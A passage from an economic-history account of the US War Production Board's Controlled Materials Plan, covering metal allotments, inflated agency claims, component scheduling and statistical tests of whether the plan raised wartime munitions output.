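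By January 1945, the date of that handbook, the WPB had added a category between the two classes, the "Class A civilian type end product". The claimant agency could allot metal for these products directly to the manufacturer or leave that to the WPB's division. Farm machinery, which had been Class B in December 1942, was now in this category. The Department of Agriculture had since become a claimant, so it could allot the metal.

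### Repairs and supplies

Factories also use metal that never becomes part of a product, such as replacements for broken pipes and worn-out tools. The bills of materials left this metal out, though a mill that could not repair its rollers would soon have stopped making steel.

The WPB handled maintenance, repair and operating supplies outside the chain of contracts. According to *Full Tide of War*, the vice chairman for operations worked out most of the requirements for these supplies, including those of mines and mills, and his office and other WPB divisions enforced the allocations. Regulation 5 gave firms one standard way to buy the supplies. They used a priority rating and a symbol assigned by the regulation instead of waiting for an allotment from a customer. Regulation 5A did the same for government bodies.

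In May 1943 officials ruled that firms could use the procedure for branch offices and salesrooms as well as factories. Four days later they classed certain kinds of shoe wire as an operating supply, so that footwear manufacturers could buy it under Regulation 5.

### A narrower plan than its predecessor

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan was a retreat from central planning, and that historians have misread it as the American high point. The Production Requirements Plan had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and WPB officials had tried to decide how much of each one every plant should have. The new plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Except for Class B products and supplies, the WPB decided only how much each agency should have. In principle, the plan also ruled out special efforts to speed metal to individual projects. They conclude that officials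 had accepted that detailed planning could not work.

The War Production Board's November 1942 instructions allowed other materials to be added to the plan, and *Full Tide of War* mentions later additions, but steel, copper and aluminum remained its core. Everything else stayed under the priority system or separate orders. In June 1943 the board had separate orders for ethyl alcohol, benzene and balsa wood.

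The planning may not have become less detailed. Somebody still had to work out how much steel went into each ramp, when the ramp maker would need it and how much he should lose if the Navy's share fell. Under the Production Requirements Plan, officials in Washington had tried to do this from the plants' own reports. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, procurement officers and contractors did it, and they knew more about the product. The WPB kept the detailed work for Class B products, from marine winches to lawn mowers, because no single agency or contractor could do it. So the change was mainly in who did the detailed planning. Firms now did much of it, and their authority over their suppliers' steel came from the allotments rather than from Congress or the president. They held that authority only as long as the WPB kept issuing allotments.

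## Who decided the cuts, and how were inflated claims handled?

A contractor could pass on only the steel that an agency had given him, and the Requirements Committee decided each agency's share. Every quarter, officers with good reason to exaggerate sent the committee claims for more metal than the mills could supply.

### One man's decision

By 1944 the committee was dividing the metal among 13 claimants, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). One was the WPB's own vice chairman for operations, who obtained metal for the makers of bolts, motors and other goods that every programme used.

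An order that Eberstadt drew up in November 1942 made him responsible both for allocating the metal and for carrying out the allocations. As chairman of the committee, he heard the claims, consulted his staff and made tentative decisions, clearing important ones with Nelson. He then instructed the WPB's materials and industry divisions, which also reported to him. Each industry division had a smaller requirements committee, where the main claimants tried to agree on a balanced programme within his totals.

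Manufacturers also needed some idea of what they would get in later quarters, so the committee made advance allotments. Programmes that would obviously continue at the same rate got as much as in the current quarter, while those likely to shrink might get only half or three-quarters as much. The agency could then sign contracts for its most urgent work, and the WPB avoided committing metal to weapons that the services might cancel.

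### Why every agency asked for too much

Early in the defence programme officials often planned for too little. After February 1942 nearly all the errors were in planning for too much, according to *Full Tide of War*. Supply officers allowed too many tons of steel for each tank, and too many spare parts. They also set completion dates earlier than the rest of the programme required. Some tried to finish equipment in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years, while goods for the African landings were held up for lack of the steel and valves it used.

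Most of these officers wanted their own programme to succeed and gave little thought to anyone else's. But an agency that expected a cut had a reason to overstate its needs deliberately, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out. Suppose two agencies each need 60 tons, the mills can supply 100, and the committee cuts every claim by the same proportion. If both tell the truth, each gets 50 tons. If one asks for 90 and the other for 60, the first gets the 60 tons it needs and the second gets 40. If both ask for 90, each gets 50 again, but the shortage looks like 80 tons when it is really 20.

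The committee therefore couldn't safely cut every claim by the same percentage. WPB staff who had no programme of their own examined whether a claimant needed as much as it asked for, and as soon. *Full Tide of War* credits these reviews with important reductions and says they usually helped the programmes by bringing them into better balance, though this is a civilian agency's view of a dispute with the military. Reviewers could check claims against the bills of materials and, by the spring of 1944, against a year's records of allotments and shipments.

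### The claims for late 1943

Landon-Lane and Rockoff take their figures for the second half of 1943 from the WPB's quarterly reports on the plan. In the fourth quarter the agencies asked for 19.599 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the estimated supply of 15.376 million.

| Fourth quarter of 1943 | Agencies asked for | Estimated supply | WPB allotted | Agencies passed on | Share passed on |
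|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.599 | 15.376 | 16.699 | 15.890 | 95.2% |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.944 | 2.409 | 2.607 | 2.417 | 92.7% |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450.4 | 345.0 | 363.8 | 331.0 | 91.0% |
| Copper-base alloys (million pounds) | 2,175.5 | 1,819.0 | 1,895.8 | 1,823.4 | 96.2% |
| Aluminum (million pounds) | 803.4 | 782.5 | 728.0 | 685.7 | 94.2% |

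The paper gives two figures for the carbon steel that the WPB allotted that quarter, 16.699 million tons in the table and 16.898 million in the text. The text describes its figure as about 85 percent of the amount requested and 9.9 percent more than the supply, but the first percentage fits the table's figure and only the second fits the text's. Using the table's figure, the WPB allotted 8.6 percent more than the supply. Either way, the agencies got roughly six-sevenths of what they asked for.

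The supply figures also need some care, because those for the third quarter seem to be estimates from before the quarter began, while those for the fourth look closer to what the mills actually shipped. This may explain why the WPB allotted 7 percent less aluminum than the supply, although the agencies wanted more. The mills may have produced more than officials expected when they made the allotments.

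For the other metals, the WPB allotted more than it expected the mills to produce, even though its booklet *Controlled Materials Plan* gave a balance between supply and demand as the plan's fundamental purpose. One of the WPB's quarterly reports from 1943 suggests that officials did this to press the mills to keep production at its maximum. *War Production in 1944* says that the committee allotted too much on purpose because it knew that some allotments would never turn into orders.

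Pressure on the mills probably explains 1943 better. In the third quarter the WPB allotted 11 percent more carbon steel than it expected, yet its report for that quarter treated the unused allotments as a surprise. By the first quarter of 1944 the committee was openly debating how large an allowance to make for unused allotments.

### Allotments that never became orders

In the third quarter of 1943, the WPB allotted 16.383 million tons of carbon steel to the agencies, which passed only 15.261 million tons, or 93.2 percent, on to their contractors. Officials called this shrinkage allotment attrition. It apparently continued, with contractors ordering less than their allotments and mills shipping less than contractors ordered, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no figures for those stages.

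The Army's official history, R. Elberton Smith's *The Army and Economic Mobilization* (1959), gives four causes, which they summarize:

- Agencies had overstated their requirements.
- Requirements fell after the WPB had issued the allotments.
- Some holders kept part of their allotment as an emergency reserve.
- Some found controlled materials from other sources.

An allotment could also go unused when the agency's original claim had been honest. The War Production Board noted that the plants an agency had chosen might lack the machines or workers to use the metal in time, or that the agency might be unable to move the metal to another part of its programme before the quarter ended.

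The committee had to allow for attrition, the share of allotments that never became orders. If agencies passed on 93.2 percent of their allotments and contractors used everything they received, the WPB would have to allot about 107 tons to produce orders for 100. It could allot more if contractors also left some unused. But if officials allowed for too much attrition, the mills would receive more valid orders than they could fill, and a customer with an allotment number might have to wait, as customers with top ratings had in 1942. In early 1944 the agencies told the committee that they had improved their procedures and would waste less. If so, the committee could use a smaller allowance, though each agency preferred a larger allotment for itself.

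How much the surplus allotments reveal about the scarcity of metal bears on whether the plan raised output.

### The aircraft office's two sets of books

The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, allocated extruded aluminum, which manufacturers shape by forcing it through a die. Novick, Anshen and Truppner write in their 1949 account of the wartime controls that the office kept a "double set of books" for a time.

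Landon-Lane and Rockoff interpret the passage to mean that the office told the WPB it needed more extrusions than its aircraft required, to get as large a share as possible, and that the WPB granted less, based on actual production. Under the plan's rules the office should then have reduced its aircraft schedule to match, but on their reading it did not, and for a while the WPB did not force it to. Claims and actual production came into line after two quarters, around January 1944 by the dates in the paper. The passage concerns only aluminum extrusions, but they think later remarks in the book suggest that the practice was general.

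An honest agency would have had to give up aircraft when its allotment fell short, but the Dayton office could instead give up metal it had claimed for no specific use. The WPB could check claims against bills of materials and shipments, but it relied on the claiming agency to report its needs and enforce the cuts.

### Valves, motors and bearings

Components still moved under priority ratings, which failed for them as they had for steel in 1942. The Navy might get electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year while an urgent Army order waited. The services had made matters worse by underestimating how many components they would need, which delayed factory expansion. Some contractors also ordered too late, while others asked for too much too early, partly to spur manufacturers on.

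The WPB had already begun to schedule a few components, including machine tools, compressors and the jewel bearings in instruments. General Scheduling Order M-293, issued on 26 February 1943, extended scheduling to a long list of components, with stricter rules for scarcer items. Manufacturers of the least critical components only had to report their capacity and orders. Makers of the next group, marked "X", also had to submit delivery schedules and could ship only on schedules that the WPB had approved. For the scarcest components, marked "Y", customers needed the WPB's approval before placing an order. The WPB could choose the plant, and the plant had to accept the order if the customer met its regular price and terms.

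Officials could also freeze a schedule, so that no one could move an order forward by getting a higher rating or sending someone to the factory to press for it. When one plant had too many orders and another had spare capacity, they moved some of the work, even between competitors. They tried to send difficult orders to the plants that could handle them and easier ones elsewhere.

But they still could not always tell what a valve was for. The Component Scheduling Plan, which began as a voluntary scheme on 1 June 1943, applied the Controlled Materials Plan's method for metal to components. For certain programmes, including ships, tanks and synthetic rubber plants, the prime contractor sent his subcontractors the contract number, the end product and the quantities required. They passed this on to their own suppliers, so each manufacturer could see when his part would be needed for the final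 product.

The WPB made the procedure compulsory in September 1943 for components in a new class, "Z". It abolished the class in February 1944 because the paperwork and the time it took had made the system unworkable. The same method worked for steel, perhaps because steel is much simpler to describe. Mills shipped plate by the ton, but an engine had parts that were themselves assemblies, each with its own suppliers and delivery dates.

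The War Production Board (WPB) claimed in a report that after February 1943 no major programme suffered undue delay for lack of materials or components. But the same report says that components "plagued" the WPB for at least half of 1943, and that in the autumn of 1944 landing craft and military vehicles were short of engine spare parts. Officials then stationed scheduling officers in the seven most critical engine plants. In other emergencies they issued directives with the highest rating, AAA, to divert components to urgent work such as landing craft. These directives did not work on schedules the WPB had frozen, so one of its remedies sometimes blocked another.

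The claim looks more plausible for metal than for components. By the second quarter of 1944, manpower and certain common components had replaced steel, copper and aluminum as the limits on war production.

### Eberstadt against Wilson

Eberstadt and Wilson became vice chairmen in the same week of September 1942, with Eberstadt controlling materials and Wilson controlling production schedules. They depended on each other from the start, because factories couldn't build bombers on schedule without aluminum, and aluminum was wasted if it went to a factory that wasn't ready for it.

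Eberstadt moved quickly, with the Army's support. Wilson spent his first months in a dispute with the services, which placed the contracts and did not want a civilian changing their schedules. Proposals at the time would have put the WPB under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or replaced Nelson with an officer or with a civilian less sympathetic to foreign and domestic needs. Under a compromise reached in December, Wilson would direct the scheduling of the Army, Navy and Maritime Commission programmes, but he had to send his instructions through the services' supply branches. A Production Executive Committee, on which the War and Navy Departments held four of the seven seats, would advise him.

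Wilson and Eberstadt then fought over the WPB's industry divisions, which handled both allotments and schedules. Eberstadt controlled most of them. Wilson reportedly complained that Eberstadt's side supplied raw aluminum in sizes and shapes that plants could not turn into the extrusions his aircraft needed. On 4 February 1943 Nelson gave Wilson several divisions, including those for shipbuilding, tools, and aluminum and magnesium. Less than two weeks later Nelson asked Eberstadt to resign and put Wilson in charge of both jobs.

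Nelson told the press that he had dismissed Eberstadt because controlling materials and controlling production had become a single task and needed a single head. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also report a more personal explanation. Roosevelt had decided to replace Nelson with Bernard Baruch, the financier who had run the War Industries Board in the First World War. Nelson heard about it and, by one account, dismissed Eberstadt and announced it only hours before the president was to offer Baruch the job. Roosevelt did not want to side publicly with Baruch and the military, so he kept Nelson.

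Both explanations may be right. Nelson had begun moving divisions to Wilson before the final crisis, so the disagreement over organization was real. The threat to his own position would explain why he acted so suddenly. In his memoir he also criticized the plan itself. By the time an agency applied for metal, he wrote, the contracts had been awarded and manufacturers were already looking for supplies, so the WPB had no real control at that stage. Officials could still force a service to build less, but they were correcting decisions its procurement officers had already made.

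The services lost Eberstadt as an ally but kept much of their influence. According to *Full Tide of War*, the Production Executive Committee became the major power in the WPB after February 1943. Officers also sat on the Requirements Committee and the divisions' smaller committees, where they could delay decisions they disliked.

Some civilian officials also tried to escape the WPB's control. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, coordinated oil supplies and wanted authority over everything to do with petroleum, though its pipelines competed for steel with bombs and ships. In December 1942 Roosevelt gave him a Petroleum Administration for War that reported directly to the White House, but left control of materials with the WPB. The Rubber Director, William Jeffers, formally worked under Nelson, but a Senate committee found that Nelson had only "tenuous authority" over him. Still, neither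 Ickes nor Jeffers could build plants without the WPB's materials.

### Civilian users and small firms

The WPB's Office of Civilian Requirements received less than 1.5 percent of the carbon steel allotted in 1944, about 867,000 tons. About 65 percent of the carbon steel and 92 percent of the aluminum went to the military, the merchant fleet and exports.

Civilians got more than the civilian office's tiny share suggests, because railroads, farms, housing and utilities had their own claimants, and repairs to factories came out of a separate reserve. In the second quarter of 1944 the committee met nearly all the nonmilitary requirements, and for the first time it approved everything the Office of Defense Transportation wanted for railroad track. But the claims were not a good measure of what people wanted to buy, because WPB orders still restricted many consumer goods and nobody could claim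 steel to make them freely.

Civilian production also absorbed much of the change when military plans shifted. In the third quarter of 1944 the committee covered existing programmes in full and turned down most requests for additional civilian production. In September the services returned more than 300,000 tons of their fourth-quarter steel, more than the Office of Civilian Requirements received in any quarter that year. The WPB had set up a reserve for factories that had lost war contracts and could make civilian goods under "spot authorization". Then the fighting in Europe proved harder than expected, and the services asked for more weapons. These factories received very little of the reserve, and on 7 December the WPB ordered that nonmilitary production, with few exceptions, could not exceed the level authorized for that quarter.

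Small firms complained in 1942 that big companies seemed to get all the contracts. The Controlled Materials Plan could do little about this because metal went to the firms that held contracts, so a small machine shop that lost an order usually lost the steel for it too.

Firms making Class B products could apply to the WPB themselves, but the paperwork was a heavy burden for small users. In the last quarter of 1943, 15 percent of the applications for steel accounted for 90 percent of the tonnage, so officials spent most of their time on the remaining tenth of the tonnage. During 1944 the WPB cut the number of applications from 210,000 a year to 120,000, and its field offices handled more than half of those. It also exempted small orders and small firms from many detailed controls. These changes saved small manufacturers time but did not help them get war contracts.

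### Company men in the government

Business executives held many of the government posts that directed industry. Wilson had been president of General Electric, and Ickes recruited his deputy and other senior staff from the oil companies. Eberstadt's reorganization made this more important, because each industry division now handled almost all of the WPB's dealings with its industry and decided many allotments itself. Industry and labour committees also advised the WPB on its orders.

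Executives understood the factories, but they could misjudge what the country needed or share their industry's reluctance to expand. In 1939 Roosevelt asked a board of businessmen, under Edward Stettinius of United States Steel, to survey the nation's resources. It reported that the country did not need more steel or aluminum capacity. Critics later blamed Alcoa, the leading aluminum producer, for expanding too slowly. Once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, the company built new plants and tripled its output between 1941 and 1943. The board's advice may have been an honest mistake, since few in 1939 foresaw a war programme on that scale.

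The conflict of interest was greater when officials had to choose between firms. To move orders from one competitor to another, they needed detailed knowledge of what each plant could do, and that knowledge was also valuable to the plant's rivals. Under Wilson, the WPB scheduled scarce components, including electric motors and turbines, which General Electric made. Anyone who knew enough about motors to schedule their production had probably worked for a company that sold them.

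## Did the plan raise war output?

Most historians of the American war economy have thought that the plan raised war output. Weapons output rose by more than three-quarters between 1942 and 1943, while the War Production Board was introducing the Controlled Materials Plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff later examined the same years month by month and found that most of the rise came before the plan was fully in force.

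### The case for the plan

In *The Struggle for Survival* (1951), the journalist Eliot Janeway noted that US output of finished munitions rose from over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, at nearly the same prices. He wrote that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider his book by far the most influential account of the mobilization, and they quote several later writers who took the same view. Smith's Army history likened the launch of the plan to D-Day. A 1989 biography of Eberstadt by Robert Perez and Edward Willett went further and claimed that the plan broke the major bottlenecks in little more than a month.

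Others were more careful. The economic historian Alan Milward wrote in 1977 that the government's main priority decisions took effect only with the plan, and suggested that without it there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. Paul Koistinen, whose 2004 history covers the whole mobilization, thought the plan was of "great importance" but saw it as one part of a larger system. The economist Seymour Harris argued as early as 1945 that the plan's admirers had oversold it. *Full Tide of War*, the government's own account of its work, refers to Eberstadt's "epochal reforms" but credits the record to the whole set of wartime controls, including the programme cuts and the scheduling of components.

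There were good reasons to expect the plan to help. When the government holds prices down, buyers hoard, spend time hunting for supplies and sometimes bribe suppliers, and rationing reduces all three. Officials also hoped that an agency that had to shrink its programme to fit its steel would need fewer workers, machines and uncontrolled materials, which would ease the overload on the rest of the economy.

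Every set of annual figures shows a large rise. Kuznets's figures are lower than the WPB's partly because he doubted the prices. Many contractors worked on a cost-plus basis, and he judged that war factories in the first half of 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime factories had been in 1939. Tank manufacturers, for example, had had far less time to improve their methods than tractor manufacturers had.

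| Billions of dollars, constant 1943 prices or costs | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions (WPB) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| Gross war output, adjusted for efficiency (Kuznets) | 7.4 | 28.7 | 48.2 | not available |
| National security spending (the economist John Kendrick) | 14.4 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 92.0 |

Even this table poses a problem for Janeway's account. By the WPB's count, munitions output grew by $23 billion in 1942, when officials were still relying on ratings and the Production Requirements Plan. It grew by $25 billion in 1943, and by only $5 billion in 1944, the first full calendar year of the Controlled Materials Plan. The smaller increase in 1944 partly reflects cancelled orders, so it is not evidence against the plan, but rapid growth had plainly begun before the plan took effect.

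### The monthly figures

Annual totals can also mislead about when a change happened. Suppose output starts at 30 in January 1942 and rises by 4 every month for two years. It averages 52 in the first year and 100 in the second, so the annual total nearly doubles even though the monthly increase stays the same.

Rockoff himself had credited the plan in a 1984 book on price controls. He changed his mind in a 1996 paper he wrote alone, *The Paradox of Planning in World War II*, which suggested that money had mattered more than historians recognized. His joint paper with Landon-Lane, revised in 2013, adds statistical tests. It is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates such papers without peer review.

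The paper's main evidence is the WPB's monthly index of munitions production, which values each weapon at a fixed price, usually that of August 1943. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, the index had been climbing quickly for a year and a half and had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Output rose by only about 16 percent between then and the peak.

Kuznets's quarterly estimates show even less growth. His preferred series for net war output rose just 2.3 percent from the second quarter of 1943 to the fourth. The difference is probably due to his series' wider coverage. It is close to the WPB's broader total, which includes war construction and new factories as well as munitions. Spending on that construction fell by about a third between 1942 and 1943, which would have offset some of the growth in weapons. The munitions index is the better guide to the plan's effect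 on weapons output, and it is consistent with a somewhat larger effect.

The metals had become less scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943, a month before the plan became compulsory, aluminum production in October, and steel production in March 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the later declines to falling orders, since the mills could have made more. According to an official history of the WPB's steel division that they cite, mills making ferroalloy steel had spare capacity throughout the plan.

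They draw the same conclusion from the allotments that never became orders. An allotment is valuable when buyers want more metal than is available. If agencies and contractors let allotments lapse because they had overstated their needs or found metal elsewhere, the allotments cannot have been worth much. Unused allotments would point to a real shortage only if they had been hoarded for emergencies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because allotments passed down a chain of contracts and firms could not trade them. One firm could be left with steel it had no workers to use while another was short. Aluminum offers a cleaner test. A statistician who studied the industry in 1946 found no substantial change in overdue orders for the metal under the plan, though they should have fallen if the plan was clearing bottlenecks.

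Steel is the strongest evidence against the sceptics. It was probably the scarcest of the controlled metals, and its production kept rising for eight months after the plan became compulsory. But officials were already more worried about components. *Full Tide of War* describes Nelson's reorganization of February 1943 as partly a recognition that materials control had become less urgent.

### Looking for a turning point

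If the plan transformed production, output growth should have changed at about the time the plan took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested for this without choosing a date in advance. For each month, they measured how much better the data fit if the trend changed then, and they checked whether the largest improvement was greater than chance would produce.

The method can find only one break at a time, so they applied it to two overlapping periods, July 1940 to April 1943 and January 1942 to December 1944, and then searched the stretch between the two breaks. They checked the results with a test by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that allows several breaks at once. For nearly all the series they examined month-to-month changes, because a shock to the levels in one month carried over into all the later ones, which can produce spurious results.

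| Series | Breaks in trend | Average monthly change in each period, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| All munitions | January 1942, December 1943 | 0.65, then 4.35, then −0.77 |
| Aircraft | January 1942, April 1944 | 0.59, then 4.96, then −4.44 |
| Ships | January 1942, November 1943 | 0.71, then 4.50, then −1.43 |
| Communication equipment | January 1942, January 1944 | 0.41, then 5.29, then −1.41 |
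| Guns | January 1942, January 1943, December 1943 | 0.59, then 6.17, then 2.00, then −2.54 |
| Ammunition | January 1942, February 1943, December 1943 | 0.93, then 2.45, then 2.84, then 2.49 |
| Combat and motor vehicles | None | 1.73 throughout |

The first break comes just after Pearl Harbor, except for vehicles, perhaps because the Army could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines without waiting for new factories. The last break comes in late 1943 or early 1944 for most series, when growth slowed or output began to fall. No series has a break between April and October 1943. The two methods gave different results for a leftover category of other supplies. The first found that its growth slowed in September 1942, and the second found no breaks.

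Only ammunition and guns have a break in early 1943, after the WPB had announced the plan and before it took effect. Gun output began to grow much more slowly in January, and ammunition output began to grow slightly faster in February. If the plan's supporters credit it with the faster growth in ammunition, they would also have to explain the slower growth in guns.

The paper then compares growth rates with and without the plan, while allowing for unemployment. A country can expand munitions output easily when many people are out of work, but growth slows as it approaches full employment, whatever officials do. For each series, the paper relates the monthly percentage change in output to the number of unemployed the month before and to whether the plan was in force. The data run from January 1942 to the month when the series peaked, so that later cancellations would not count against the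 plan.

Unemployment had the expected effect on total munitions output and on most of its parts. The plan's estimated effect was positive for every series except aircraft, but none of the estimates could be distinguished from zero. The plan added an estimated 1.16 percentage points to monthly growth in total munitions output, with a t-statistic of 0.41. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually look for a value of at least about 2. The authors call the results weak evidence of a positive effect.

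These figures imply a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4.5 points a month to a gain of nearly 7. Output grew by only about 3 percent a month between July and the peak, so the test was too imprecise to detect a useful plan. Unemployment was also falling as the plan came in, and with only about five months between the compulsory start and the December break, the effects of the plan and of falling unemployment are hard to separate.

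The estimate can still be used to judge Janeway's claim that the plan produced an annual rise of $25 billion. If the plan added 1.16 points to growth in each of the last five months of 1943, it produced roughly $1 billion of extra munitions that year. Even the top of the estimate's range gives less than $5 billion. Counting from the partial start in April would about double both figures.

### Efficiency, shipyards and aircraft factories

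Even if the plan did not increase output, it might have saved metal or labour. Munitions output per ton of steel peaked in December 1943 after a small spurt that the plan may have caused, but it had already been rising and had spurted in the same way before. Output relative to nonferrous metals jumped about six months after the plan became compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute that jump to aircraft manufacturers, who were using up their stocks because they expected large cuts in orders.

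Output per munitions worker more than doubled between September 1941 and September 1942, well before the plan. It grew by about 2 percent a month over the following year and about 3 percent a month from September to December 1943. The finding that growth did not accelerate seems a little too strong for those last three months, although output per worker had fallen back by June 1944.

The Maritime Commission recorded the cost and labour hours of every ship, so its shipyards can be studied more closely. They were also among the biggest users of carbon steel. Labour productivity in these yards rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later, and the paper treats this as the most the plan could have contributed. Much of the gain must have had other causes. Yards that built the same ship repeatedly got faster at it, partly by cutting parts from standard templates,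 as former workers at destroyer yards told two other researchers.

The 12 percent figure is an upper limit only if productivity would not have fallen without the plan. It also covers only labour, and the plan might have helped the shipyards without changing hours per ton, for instance by giving the Navy's yards steel that the Commission's yards were not ready to use.

The best evidence that the plan changed how the yards behaved is the fall in their steel stocks, which reached their lowest point, measured in months of use, in August 1943. But stocks had started falling after May, perhaps because the yards were working at full capacity, and they later rose again to the levels of the early war years. If the plan had forced the yards to manage with less, their stocks should have stayed low. In 1944 the Commission switched to faster ships, and machinery and skilled labour limited its output more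 than steel did, so the plan could have helped these yards mainly in the second half of 1943.

Aircraft output peaked in March 1944, and productivity in the industry kept rising for several quarters after July 1943, so on timing alone the plan might have contributed. A 1945 Labor Department study pointed to other causes. In 1942 the factories had hired inexperienced workers before they were needed, and skilled workers had spent much of their time training them. New plants opened in 1943, each building a single model in long runs. The aircraft office in Dayton also ignored the plan's limits for part of this time. By the paper's dating, it brought its claims into line with them three months after aluminum production peaked and only two months before aircraft production did.

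Ilzetzki (2020), in a preliminary draft titled *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity*, used wartime archives to study individual airframe plants and found that larger government purchases raised their productivity. The draft does not test the plan, but its finding suggests that output per worker could have surged even without better allocation of metal.

### A gold rush

Landon-Lane and Rockoff tentatively offer another explanation for the boom. Factories take time to build and workers take time to train, so munitions were bound to arrive well after the government ordered them. In their account, money prompted the building and training. They compare 1942 with the California gold rush, when people left their farms because the government paid a fixed price for gold far above the cost of digging it up.

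In 1942 firms saw that the government would pay well for weapons and for the factories to make them. After-tax corporate profits, in 1939 prices, rose from $6.0 billion in 1941 to $9.0 billion in 1942. Newcomers did especially well. Richard Reynolds used his political connections to get a government loan and entered aluminum refining, and Henry Kaiser went into ships, magnesium, steel and aircraft. Workers followed the high wages. In southern Indiana, a DuPont powder plant drew so many people to a town of 800 that its population reached 15,000, and many of them had no job or house.

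This fits the monthly figures well, since growth accelerated sharply in January 1942, long before anyone had an allotment. It also agrees with accounts that stress the country's initial advantages. *Industrial Mobilization*, a chapter in a later history of the war effort, denies that the output was a miracle, given America's raw materials, transport, skilled workforce and the two oceans that protected it.

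But profit does not fully explain the shift to war production in 1942. One of Nelson's first orders as chairman of the WPB stopped car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February. According to Gropman, the car industry went on to make more than half of all aircraft engines and 80 percent of tanks and tank parts. Car makers might have converted some of their plants for profit alone, but probably not all of them within weeks while customers still wanted cars. The government also financed many of the new factories, so it carried much of the risk that manufacturers would otherwise have borne.

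A gold rush can explain why so many firms turned to munitions, but not how they shared a fixed supply of steel, which was the problem the plan was designed to solve. The paper's main answer is that the shortage had eased by the time the plan began.

### Objections to the timing argument

The WPB announced the plan in November 1942, so the plan might have changed behaviour before it took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that it did. Few manufacturers trusted the WPB by then, and Business Week put "final" in quotation marks when it reported the final plan. A firm that expected strict rationing in eight months also had a good reason to stock up in the meantime.

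When the plan was announced, Time wrote that it was in essence what everyone had expected, and referred readers to its own report of early October. On 1 October Baruch had telegraphed Roosevelt that the WPB's new organization would start a large increase in every line of production within 60 days, but the monthly production figures show no general acceleration that winter.

These arguments leave out one possible early effect of the announcement. From mid-November, contractors had to prepare bills of materials and the agencies had to add them up, which may have exposed excessive claims months before the first allotment. Any benefit would have been gradual, though, and the tests are poor at detecting gradual changes.

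If steel took four or five months to become a finished tank or ship, the first metal allotted under the plan, in the spring of 1943, reached the Army and Navy as weapons in the late summer or autumn. Almost everything delivered before then came from metal that officials had distributed under the older systems, so the plan could not have produced the great rise in output of 1942 and early 1943. Its main effect on deliveries would have come just as the services began to cut their orders, so even a very good plan might have had little visible effect on the munitions index.

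It is harder to know whether the plan prevented a collapse. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that an aircraft factory with trained workers, established suppliers and solved technical problems can normally keep producing at a high rate as long as orders continue. That is usually true in peacetime, but it was not true during the stoppages of 1942. Their own figures support a better answer, because total munitions output kept growing at about the same pace through those stoppages. The older system wasted a great deal but did not cause production to collapse, and by 1943 it would have had more metal to distribute.

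The older system had also begun to change. *Full Tide of War* reports that the Production Requirements Plan, despite its faults, had helped production in many places. A fair test would compare the Controlled Materials Plan with an improved version of its predecessor, but nobody can observe how that version would have performed.

The programme cuts may deserve more of the credit than either plan. According to the official history, reducing the military's goals was a major first step, without which the other controls would have been useless. The effects of the cuts and the Controlled Materials Plan are hard to separate because both came out of the same dispute. A HistoryNet article describes an autumn compromise in which the military accepted that its goals should not far exceed what industry could make, and Nelson accepted a Controlled Materials Plan that involved soldiers as well as civilians.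 The Army made its last big cut for 1942 ten days after the WPB announced the plan.

The plan might have mattered mainly by making these cuts last. The Army had already lowered its programme and then raised it again once that year, and a fixed quantity of steel made another increase harder. If so, part of the plan's contribution would be the orders that the services never placed, which output indexes don't measure.

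### The mix of weapons

All these tests measure how much the country produced. The Requirements Committee spent much of its time deciding what the metal should be used for, and an index with fixed prices cannot show whether it chose well. If the committee moved steel from a battleship due in 1946 to landing craft needed in 1944, the index might not change at all, though the armed forces would be much better off. Milward's claim about landing craft is therefore compatible with everything Landon-Lane and Rockoff found.

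Landing craft, however, were in short supply. The economist Alexander Field, in a 2022 book on the economic consequences of the mobilization, blames the Navy, which had shown little interest in them because it assumed that the first assaults would quickly capture working ports. A January 2024 post summarizing the book on the economics site Econlib also quotes Churchill's complaint that a hundred or two of these vessels had limited the plans of two great empires. Other observers point out that the Navy had given landing craft a lower priority to build ships for the Battle of the Atlantic, which may have been a sensible choice. The Controlled Materials Plan left this decision to the Navy and could supply steel for landing craft only once the programme included enough of them.

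Field finds more broadly that the war made American manufacturing less productive. The abstract of a conference paper, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, cites his work as showing that productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories suddenly and temporarily changed what they made. This need not contradict the rise in output per munitions worker. A company that switched to bombers after decades of making cars would lose efficiency at first, then recover some of it as its workers learned. Kuznets's adjustment for inexperienced war factories rests on the same idea.

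Synthetic rubber shows that rationing metal could do little to correct an earlier bad decision. Japan had cut off nearly all natural rubber by April 1942, and the government chose to make most of the key ingredient of synthetic rubber from petroleum, although chemists favoured alcohol and the country had a huge grain surplus. According to the Econlib post, the petroleum plants were running at about 5 percent of their rated capacity a year into the programme, while the alcohol plants eventually ran at nearly 170 percent. Some readers disputed this account, noting that manufacturers stayed with petroleum after the war and that Europe needed the grain for food. But if Field is right, the WPB could have allotted steel to the rubber programme perfectly and still ended up with the wrong factories.

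## How much did the state own while the plan ran?

"Allocation without ownership" is a fair description of the Controlled Materials Plan, which transferred no property, but not of the war economy. The plan ran alongside an expansion of public ownership that had no precedent in the United States. The government owned the synthetic rubber plants that Field criticizes and the factories that made most of the country's aircraft and magnesium. *Public Factories* (Dodge and Sitaraman, 2026) draws on Mark Wilson's history *Destructive Creation* for an estimate that the federal government owned nearly 25 percent of the country's industrial plant, by value, at the end of the war.

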